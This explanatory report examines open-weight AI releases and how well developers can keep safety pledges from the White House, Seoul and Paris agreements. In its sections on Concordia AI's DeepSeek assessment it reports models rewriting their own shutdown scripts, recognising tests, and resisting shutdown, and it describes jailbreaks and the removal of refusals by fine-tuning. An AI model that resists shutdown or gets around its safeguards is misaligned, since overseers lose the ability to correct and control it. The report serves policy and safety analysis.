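# Open-weight AI developers and agreements on how AI is deployed

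## What are open-weight models and AI deployment agreements?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it. Users can reach a closed model only through a service its developer controls. Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in China all publish weights. Anthropic keeps its Claude models closed, as OpenAI does with its main GPT line.

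A deployment agreement is a pledge, code or pact in which developers accept limits on how they release or offer models. Governments and industry bodies have drawn up a series of these agreements since 2023, mostly for frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability of their time. Some of the companies that signed also publish model weights. This is awkward because many of the commitments are easiest to keep when the developer runs the model itself.

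### What a download contains and omits

A language model converts text into numbers and combines them with its weights, which are also numbers, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The result is a probability for every possible next fragment of text. During training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make its predictions slightly better. This takes a great deal of computing power, but someone who obtains the finished weights does not have to repeat the training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats the weights as the component that matters most for governance, because access to them lets an outsider repurpose a model.

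A model's weights are stored as files. Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026. The model has 816 billion parameters (another word for weights) and uses 42 billion of them for any one fragment of text, according to the model card (the developer's own description of the model) that Lambert (2026) quotes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. At two bytes each, the weights come to about 1.6 terabytes, which fits on a single consumer hard drive, although running the model takes specialised hardware. Other open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

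The download normally also includes a few smaller files, which contain a description of the model's architecture, the rules for splitting text into fragments, the model card and a licence. It usually leaves out the training data, the full training code and the safeguards that run on a provider's servers (filters, monitoring and account bans). A model's tendency to refuse certain requests is included, because training builds it into the weights. For this reason, Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before release, and in the model card it advises anyone deploying the model to add their own guardrails.

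The missing layer can affect how a model behaves. In one test, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without provider-side guardrails and in 12% with filters active, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The test covered one behaviour in one model, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other behaviours or models.

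The safety training built into a released model is easy to alter. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a released model, can change both what the model does and what it refuses, and it costs a small fraction of what the original training did. Özcan and colleagues point out that users who fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its safety training without noticing, and that standard tests often miss the change.

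"Open-source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", though companies often use the two interchangeably. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for models released with their weights, training data and code, which together let others study or reproduce a model. His examples come largely from outside the big companies: Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, OLMo from the nonprofit Ai2, SmolLM from Hugging Face, and the community project Marin. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, because much of their data is public but not all. Commercial releases are usually much less open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The distinction matters less for deployment agreements than for science, because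 a developer gives up control over use when it publishes the weights, whether or not it also publishes the data.

### Ways to release a model

In 2023 the policy researcher Irene Solaiman proposed treating the release of AI models as a gradient instead of a choice between open and closed. Lambert's *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026) names licences, running costs and access to data among the factors that determine where a model falls on this gradient. Five positions on it come up repeatedly in safety agreements and arguments about them.

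A developer that uses a model only internally decides which employees and systems may run it, can log everything they do with it, and can switch it off. Theft of the weights is the main way to lose that control.

Staged access means giving a model first to a few vetted users and widening access as evidence comes in. The developer chooses the users, sets the pace, and can halt or reverse the process if something goes wrong. This control depends on users reaching the model through the developer's own service. In February 2023, Meta tried a form of staged access with model weights, sending its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it. Within about a week, a copy was circulating on public file-sharing networks.

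With a public API (application programming interface), anyone with an account can send requests to the model from their own software, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Chat apps work the same way from the developer's side. The developer no longer picks its users one by one, but every request still passes through its servers, so it can filter or limit requests, ban accounts, or replace the model for everyone overnight.

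Publishing weights under a restrictive licence replaces this technical control with a legal claim. The current example is Muse Spark Open. Its licence, as Lambert summarises it, requires products to display "Built with Muse", binds users to an acceptable use policy, and requires any company with revenue above $20 million a month to negotiate a separate licence to deploy the model. The same terms cover the model's outputs and any models derived from it. It is doubtful that such terms change anyone's behaviour. Lambert writes that almost nobody complies with such display requirements, and he expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's earlier models for Chinese military purposes, which their licence expressly prohibited. A licence probably does restrain a large company with lawyers and something to lose, but it does little to deter an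 anonymous attacker, the main concern of safety agreements.

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 come from ordinary software and allow nearly any use, modification and redistribution, provided that the copyright and licence notices stay attached. The developer still controls its brand, its own hosted service and what it releases next, but it cannot reliably tell who is using the model. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond DeepSeek* that no central source has complete information on how open models spread, because people can run them on any sufficiently powerful machine. Researchers rely instead on partial evidence such as download counts.

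Developers often use two of these routes for the same model. DeepSeek offers its models through its own website and API and also publishes weights, mostly under the MIT licence. A policy it published on 3 December 2026 requires separate approval for each route, so approval for the hosted service no longer implies approval for download.

Once a developer makes a model's weights public, other companies can distribute and run the model. A host, such as Hugging Face, stores weights for download. An inference provider runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it, often in competition with the developer. If DeepSeek withdrew a model from its own API, customers could still use it through an inference provider that had kept the weights.

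### Who publishes weights in late 2026

| Developer | Country | Latest open model | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Meta's own, with use restrictions and a revenue limit |
| Mistral | France | Clipstral, a small search model (late 2026) | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (October 2026) | MIT for most releases |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8 (2026) | Apache 2.0 for the earlier Qwen3 |
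| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | China | GLM-5.3 (late summer 2026) | Zhipu's own GLM-5.3 licence |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Modified MIT for the earlier Kimi K2 |
| Institute of Foundation Models | United Arab Emirates | K2-Horizon-375B (September 2026) | Apache 2.0 |

The DeepSeek entry follows Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*. The Zhipu licence and the Emirati model appear in Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight releases. Clipstral appeared recently in AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* news feed. With only 1.24 billion parameters, it is a poor guide to what Mistral can build. Mistral announced a much stronger model, Mistral Large 4, in October, but had not published its weights by the middle of that month. The American start-up Reflection had also announced its first model, Beam, but had not published its weights by then.

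Chinese developers lead in open-weight models. Lambert estimated in October that, without Muse Spark Open and Beam, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have ranked above the best Western one. He placed Muse Spark Open close to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models are only a little over four months behind the closed frontier.

Meinhardt and colleagues report that some licences became less restrictive during 2025. Alibaba had limited some Qwen 2.5 models to research, and DeepSeek had restricted large-scale commercial use of its V3, but both companies turned to Apache 2.0 and MIT licences for their next major releases. By October 2026, however, Lambert was reporting that other prominent open developers had also adopted revenue limits like Meta's, to take a share when inference providers resell their models. These newer restrictions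 protect developers' income but do little to limit dangerous use.

### The agreements

The first of the current agreements dates from 21 July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, which Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to those more powerful than the frontier at the time, for which the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as reference points. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety research and information-sharing. Membership is voluntary and has no statutory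 basis.

Sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and Zhipu, initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which the British and South Korean governments convened in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks, which are a developer's rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and deciding whether to release them. A framework may include red lines, which are levels of danger at which the developer says it will not release a model. The Seoul commitments are voluntary, as are the AI Safety Commitments that China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed trade body, launched in December 2024 with seventeen companies, including DeepSeek.

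The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the only agreement here directly backed by a statute. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published the final version in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps developers comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does.

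Two larger pacts followed in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September President Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a short text on internal controls and outside audits. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. Trump described it as "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcement. Its AI task force has since agreed deadlines with the developers. Internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators are due by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and review committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier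 model developers* that the consequences for a company that misses them are unknown.

The Paris Call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November 2026. France published the text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine heads of state or government and nine companies as signatories. The declaration is diplomatic and creates no legal duties by itself. Mistral and Hugging Face signed, and Hugging Face's signature matters because it hosts other developers' weights. Meta is not listed, and no Chinese company signed either the Paris Call or the White House pact.

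The Dumfries House Principles, which came out in early December, are ten general statements that the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted after a meeting with King Charles III. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have signed them. LaCasse says it is unclear how binding they are.

### Control after release

Suppose a developer learns, a month after launch, that its model gives real help to people breaking into hospital networks. If the model is closed, the developer can block the relevant requests the same day, ban the accounts involved, and take the model offline if that is not enough. If the developer has published the weights, it can do those things on its own service and post a corrected version for download, but the earlier copies will keep working. The people who hold them are not obliged to switch, and the developer has no complete list of who they are.

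An agreement about conduct after release therefore assumes control that an open-weight developer has given up. The drafters in Paris evidently saw this problem. They asked developers for ways to shut down model operations "within their control", which covers a company's own servers but not anyone else's. Mistral can make and keep that commitment, but it covers a much smaller share of the model's use than it would for a developer whose model runs only on its own servers.

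Promises about what happens before release avoid this problem, because at that stage an open-weight developer has as much control over its model as any other developer. It can test the model, let outsiders examine it, or withhold the weights. After release, the hosts, the inference providers and whoever fine-tunes the model are the ones who can act, and hardly any of them have signed an agreement, apart from Hugging Face and a few large technology companies.

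## Which safety promises cannot be kept once weights are released?

A developer that publishes its weights can still keep most of what companies promised at the White House in 2023, in Seoul in 2024 and in Paris in 2026. These commitments mainly concern testing, disclosure and the decision to release, and none includes an explicit promise to monitor users for misuse or ban their accounts. Open release most undermines promises to take such measures, which appear in the safety frameworks where developers set out how they will manage risk in practice.

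*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) examines a general framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2026, and shows that many of its procedures depend on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. For risks in its middle band, the general framework relies on identity checks for users, filters on an API's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where the model runs. A developer loses all of these controls over any copy it does not host. Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI and Zhipu, so the admission comes partly from a company, Zhipu, that releases weights.

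### Sorting the promises

The table sorts the main promises into three groups. Promises marked "as written" are unaffected by publishing the weights, so a developer can still keep them. Promises marked "only before release" depend on the developer holding the only copies. Promises marked "not after release" cover a model in use, and a developer can keep them on its own service but not for copies elsewhere.

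| Promise | Where it appears | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities, partly with outside experts | White House, Seoul, Paris | As written | The developer can test before it publishes |
| Publish danger thresholds and a safety framework | Seoul | As written | This only takes a document |
| Report capabilities, limitations and known risks | White House, Seoul, Paris | As written | The same report works for any kind of release |
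| Reward outsiders who find flaws | White House, Seoul | As written | Outsiders can study the weights directly |
| Shut down operations "within their control" | Paris | As written | The wording leaves out copies that others run |
| Withhold a model whose risks exceed a threshold | Seoul | Only before release | Publication is permanent |
| Protect unreleased weights from theft | White House, Seoul | Only before release | Nobody needs to steal a public file |
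| Give access in stages | Safety frameworks | Only before release | Publication admits everyone at once |
| Label AI-generated audio and images | White House, Seoul | Not after release | People who run the model can drop the label |
| Add safeguards if risks rise | Seoul | Not after release | The developer cannot install them on other machines |
| Limit what users do | Safety frameworks | Not after release | Only the licence terms remain |
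| Monitor for misuse and ban accounts | Safety frameworks | Not after release | Requests no longer pass through the developer |
| Patch the model for every user | Safety frameworks | Not after release | Users choose whether to update |
| Withdraw the model | Safety frameworks | Not after release | The developer can delete only its own files |

The White House pact of September 2026 would also fall mostly under "as written", because it concerns internal controls and outside audits.

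Any developer can test its model, but the agreements leave some doubt about which version to test. In the 2023 commitments that the White House published, companies promised red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for every major public release within scope, with special attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, and a model's capacity to copy itself. The Seoul signatories went a little further. They agreed that risk assessments should consider how well safeguards work against "foreseeable use and misuse", according to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. Anyone who holds a model's weights can train its refusals away, so misuse of a model without refusals is foreseeable. On any fair reading, a developer that tests only the version with its refusals intact has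 not kept this promise.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers assess the maximum capability a well-resourced outsider could extract from the weights. They also argue for lower danger thresholds, because a capability that is tolerable behind a filtered API may be too dangerous to publish. The Seoul text allows this, since signatories may define thresholds by deployment context as well as capability.

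An open-weight developer can easily publish a risk threshold, but can act on it only before releasing the weights. The Seoul signatories promised not to deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds, and a developer can keep that promise by withholding the weights. The signatories also promised to keep checking whether their safeguards are adequate, and to identify more "as needed to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds". Of all the provisions in the three texts, this one fits open release worst. A model's risk can rise while its weights stay the same, for instance when someone connects it to better tools, though it can also fall as defenders improve. An open-weight developer can identify the extra safeguard it needs, which arguably satisfies the letter of the clause, but it cannot apply that safeguard to copies already in circulation.

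The promise to guard weights can be reconciled with open release because it covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, a phrase the Seoul signatories took from the White House text. Companies agreed to limit access to staff who need it, watch for insider threats and store the weights securely, all "to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release". A company that publishes its own model has sanctioned the release. When eight more companies joined in September 2023, the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described weights as "the most essential part of an AI system", but the promise still covered only unreleased ones. An open-weight developer's duty therefore ends when it publishes the weights. Until then, the duty matters as much as it does for any other developer, because a thief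 could release the model before the developer has tested it or after the developer has decided to withhold it.

Staged access lets a developer reverse course only until it publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues describe how Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages in the summer of 2026, citing dual-use risks, meaning that the same abilities can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The company first gave vetted security partners access in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Zhipu could have stopped or gone back a step at any point before publication, but it could not undo the release of the weights.

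A developer that releases its weights can only partly keep a promise to label AI-generated content. The White House commitment covers audio and visual content, so it doesn't apply to text-only models. A developer of image or speech models can add a watermark on its own service and build tools that detect it. But someone who runs the weights independently can leave the watermark out, and Tse and colleagues point out that further changes to the model can remove a marker built into the weights. The promise was meant to let users tell whether content is AI-generated, and even a developer that ships a watermark with its model can't ensure this for copies whose operators don't cooperate.

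Incident reporting has a similar weakness. In the Paris text published by Government.nl, signatories recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures of control. An open-weight developer can report everything it learns, but it learns much less than a closed developer does, so it could keep its word and still have almost nothing to report. Tse and colleagues suggest some substitutes, such as examining modified versions on public hosting sites and studying how people abuse comparable closed services, but they concede that a gap remains.

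The Paris shutdown clause covers training, internal use and public services, and an open-weight developer has full control over the first two. Signatories also acknowledged the risk of people removing safeguards, including by "abliteration" (stripping out a model's refusals), but took on no specific duty to prevent it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration contains no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA considers it weak. Open-weight developers can comply with it partly because it requires little of them.

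### A dangerous capability found 30 days after release

Suppose two companies release equally capable models on the same day, one closed and one with public weights. Each company has tested its model and concluded that the model can find software flaws but cannot carry out a whole cyberattack alone. Thirty days later, an outside researcher connects each model to a new set of tools, and both models complete a whole attack.

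The closed developer can start by searching its logs for anyone who has already used the model this way, and warn the likely victims. It can also block requests, ban accounts, take the model offline, or let only vetted security firms use it while a replacement is trained. If the alarm turns out to be false, the developer can reverse all of these steps.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The department cited national security and acted under an export-control directive. The suspension came from a government order rather than a voluntary pledge, but it could take effect only because users reached the model through services that Anthropic controlled. A similar order to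 an open-weight developer would stop the developer's own service and the downloads it hosts, but existing copies would keep running.

The open-weight developer has the same options on its own service, but elsewhere it needs others to cooperate. It can delete the files from its page, ask hosts to remove copies, and ask inference providers to filter requests or stop offering the model. It can also post a corrected version, warn governments and security teams, and hold back its next model. But it cannot find out whether anyone has already used the capability on a private machine.

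How much these requests achieve probably depends on the model's size. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. If most people use such a model through a few inference providers, requests to those providers could reach a large share of its users. They would not reach an attacker who has kept a copy and can afford the hardware. Tse and colleagues also warn that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and repost it for people who could not have removed them themselves.

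The open-weight developer also faces a dilemma over disclosure. A closed developer can fix a problem before publishing the details. An open-weight developer that explains why users should update also tells everyone who holds the old weights what those weights can do, but if it gives no reason, fewer people will update. The White House commitments allow some discretion, as signatories have to publish findings about dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". This discretion doesn't resolve the dilemma, because secrecy would leave defenders uninformed while the old copies still worked.

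If the open-weight company had delayed publication and offered its model only through an API for the first six weeks, it would still have had all the closed developer's options when the researcher made the finding, including never publishing the weights. A delay would not catch every problem, because some capabilities take longer than six weeks to discover and others may appear only when outsiders can modify the model.

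### Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The example assumes that a developer's own service is safer than the downloaded model on its own. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) provides some evidence of how much safer. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but for a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the results. Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings.

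The testers examined cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They ran the model with and without additional guardrails, and compared it with its April predecessor, two other open-weight Chinese models (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. They used an API, without direct access to the weights. They also checked whether the model had seen benchmark questions in training and audited the logs for signs that it had recognised a test or found a shortcut.

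The model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia AI found that the model often recognised the shutdown benchmark as a test, and it advises caution in interpreting the results. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use, where the rates could be higher or lower.

Results on deliberate misuse seem more relevant to safety agreements. When testers repeatedly adjusted their prompts to get past the safeguards (adaptive jailbreaks), the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Someone who downloads the weights gets this extra protection only if they add their own guardrails, which an attacker has no reason to do.

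The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas, and it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. This limits the harm its weak safeguards can do. But the tests probably understate how badly a modified copy could behave, because testing "without guardrails" meant removing the outer filters while leaving the model's own safety training in place. Tse and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the DeepSeek assessment, write that such ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. They recommend that auditors get full access to the weights and also test altered versions.

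Outside testing can also come too late to affect a release. According to *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026), DeepSeek released the model on 13 August and Concordia AI published its assessment on 25 November. By then, people had been able to download the weights for more than three months. DeepSeek could use the findings to strengthen the filters on its own service or improve its next model, but not to reconsider the August release.

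Other testing suggests that the shutdown result was not a fluke. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese AI-safety group had found that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down, although its safety controls were stronger than those of earlier versions.

Closed models have also avoided shutdown in experiments. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a study in which Schlatter and colleagues instructed models to comply with shutdown requests. The instruction reduced shutdown avoidance to 0% in OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% in its o3, but only to 72% in xAI's Grok 4. Results for most of the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Open release therefore doesn't seem to cause the behaviour, but it does affect who can correct it. A closed provider can add such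 an instruction or a filter for all its users, while each operator of an open-weight model has to do so separately.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse because, they say, no substantial evidence supports including it. The gap between 40% and 12% is weak evidence for including it, given how often the model recognised the test.

### Promises that open-weight developers could keep but do not

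An open-weight developer cannot ban someone who runs its model on their own computer. It can still test the model and publish a safety framework, but several open-weight developers have done little of either. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is the broadest recent comparison of developers.

The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. It used mainly public documents, plus a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each only in the areas within their expertise. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades to get an overall score from 0 to 4.3.

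| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

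All four companies that failed on risk assessment publish weights. The six indicators in that area cover tests for dangerous capabilities, the methods used to elicit them, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, outside review, outside testing before release, and rewards for reporting flaws. A developer can do all of these without controlling downloaded copies. The safety-framework grades are slightly less clear, because one of the four indicators covers deployment safeguards and continuous monitoring. The other three cover how a company identifies risks, sets thresholds and assigns responsibility, all of which it can do while releasing weights.

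In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that the index penalises open-source work, and said that businesses using its models can build in the controls they need. It added that a few companies deciding in private what is safe is itself a risk. The objection has some merit for "current harms", where one indicator is whether a company stops fine-tuning from disabling its safeguards. A developer that publishes weights can hardly score well on that indicator. But Zhipu and Alibaba each earned a C- for current harms, just below OpenAI's C, so openness alone does not explain Mistral's F there, and it explains even less of Mistral's F for risk assessment.

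Two of the low scorers, Mistral and Zhipu, had also agreed in Seoul to publish a safety framework before the next summit in France, which the UK government expected in early 2025. Releasing weights did not prevent either company from writing one, but the Future of Life Institute found in the summer of 2026 that Zhipu still had no published framework, and it recommended that Mistral publish a full one.

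Events since then support this. In November, Zhipu and Concordia AI co-wrote the open-weight framework, which offers guidance for the whole field but doesn't commit Zhipu to anything about its own models. In December, DeepSeek published a policy that, according to ChinaTechNews, requires it to test models without server-side guardrails before releasing their weights. Both companies still publish weights.

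The grades have limits. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor safety work from poor disclosure, and that it cannot verify what companies report. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey, so they may do more than their grades reflect. Reviewers could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Because the evidence ends in early June, the index does not cover how Meta handled the release of Muse Spark Open in October. The exact order of the companies probably means little, but the lack of published risk assessments is harder to dismiss, because companies' promises in Seoul included disclosure.

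### When closed developers fail

Defenders of open release can fairly reply that closed developers also break or weaken their promises. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a red line. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks generally. The ability to withdraw a model is of little use if the developer is unwilling to do so. Closed developers also don't always sign agreements that would be easier for them to keep, and Google, like Meta, stayed out of the Paris Call.

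People misuse closed models as well. Tse and colleagues note that some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can override its guardrails, and that attackers have misused closed systems through their ordinary interfaces. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with publishing regular reports on malicious uses it has disrupted. Closed access does not prevent misuse, but these reports show that a provider can sometimes detect it and respond. An open-weight developer can do this only when people use the model through the developer's own service.

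Theft could remove even this advantage, because a closed developer cannot monitor, patch or withdraw a stolen copy of its model. If it had tested the model only behind filters, it would also know less about what the thieves could do with it than an open-weight developer that had tested its own model's bare weights would know about misuse of that model. Outsiders cannot easily judge how likely theft is, because companies rarely disclose how they protect their weights. The Future of Life Institute left the matter out of its grades for that reason.

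## Why do companies release weights, and how firm is that choice?

A company that publishes its weights gives away something that was expensive to make, and its rivals can start using it the same day. Companies give reasons of principle (research, wide access, spreading power), commerce and national strategy, and most give more than one kind. These reasons matter to anyone drafting an agreement because they suggest what would lead a company to hold a model back. But companies' actions are a better guide than their stated reasons, and Meta, Alibaba and Mistral have all kept some of their strongest models closed.

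### The reasons companies give

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known case for releasing weights in a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued partly from principle, saying that open models would stop power from concentrating in a few companies and would be safer because more people could examine them. Mistral had used similar language in September 2023, when it presented its first open model as the start of an alternative to an emerging AI oligopoly. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 that he wanted even small app developers to have cheap access to large models, so that a few companies would not monopolise the technology.

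Zuckerberg expanded the argument in an August 2026 essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that if only one person had an AI lawyer far better than any human one, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he expects widely shared AI to harden computer systems faster than attackers can break them. He concludes that the most dangerous course is for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

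Zuckerberg's argument about the balance of power supports wide access more directly than it supports publishing weights. A company could accept all of it and still keep its model's weights private, for example by giving everyone a free account on a closed service. Much of the essay describes agents that Meta would offer this way. With published weights, unlike an account, the provider cannot later take the model away or change its terms.

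Zuckerberg's 2024 letter also gave specific commercial reasons, starting with his complaint that Apple's control of its phones had limited what Meta could build. He did not want to depend on a rival's AI in the same way. He argued that if many outsiders built on Llama, Meta would benefit from their tools and improvements. He also wrote that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so publishing them did not cost it revenue as it would a company like OpenAI. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported doubters' view that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to disrupt the field with a free model. Time observed that the strategy had put Meta's competitors under financial pressure.

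Alibaba's commercial interest is easier to see, because it sells cloud computing. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that large models would be the next operating systems and that Alibaba wanted Qwen to be the Android of the AI era. Google lets phone makers use Android for free and earns its money elsewhere. Alibaba can likewise give Qwen away and earn money if developers who adopt it then rent Alibaba's servers.

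Liang gave a different reason in a second 36Kr interview, in July 2024. He thought a closed model would protect a company only briefly against competitors in a fast-moving field, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff. He said the company lost little by publishing papers and models, and that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work. He called open release more a matter of culture than of business, and said DeepSeek would not switch to closed models. Open release is partly a recruitment strategy, which gives DeepSeek a reason to keep publishing even when it has a model it could sell.

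Arguments from national strategy have become more prominent since then. Liang said in 2024 that China could not keep following others' research and had to contribute its own. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American open models partly because they could become standards abroad, and China's State Council endorsed open-source AI in its "AI Plus" plan a month later. In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg argues that the United States and its allies should lead the open-source ecosystem. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who heads Meta's AI work, expects developers in China to use the model and thinks this is good. A European government can also run a downloaded Mistral model without relying on an American or Chinese company.

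### Open and closed releases since 2023

| Date | Developer | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral | Mistral 7B | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| February 2024 | Mistral | Mistral Large | Closed |
| July 2024 | Meta | Llama 3.1 | Open, Meta's own licence |
| July 2024 | Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | Open for research, with a separate licence for commercial use |
| January 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Max | Closed |
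| April 2025 | Meta | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Open, Meta's own licence |
| April 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3 | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| May 2025 | Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed |
| September 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| December 2025 | Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| April 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 2026 | Meta | Muse Glimmer | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| September 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 | Undecided at launch |
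| 12 October 2026 | Meta | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark Open | Open, Meta's own licence |
| October 2026 | Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | Announced before the weights were out |

#### Meta

Zuckerberg never promised to publish everything. In 2024, he acknowledged that a big change in what models can do might make open release unsafe, as Nolan (2025) recalls in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*. In *Personal Superintelligence*, his Meta letter of 30 July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

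In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder. Only selected partners could use it, through an API in private preview, which Fortune (2026) judged even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. The Decoder reports that the launch followed a rough period in which Llama 4 had drawn criticism, so Meta closed its weights while trying to catch up.

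Meta then began to sell access to its models, which Zuckerberg had said in 2024 was not its business. The 2024 argument that openness cost Meta no revenue therefore no longer held. Meta priced the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, below comparable models, and *Meta Sparks A Price War* quotes Zuckerberg's complaint that other labs' pricing "has very high margins". Meta can afford low prices because advertising pays for its AI work, so it could put pressure on competitors without publishing weights.

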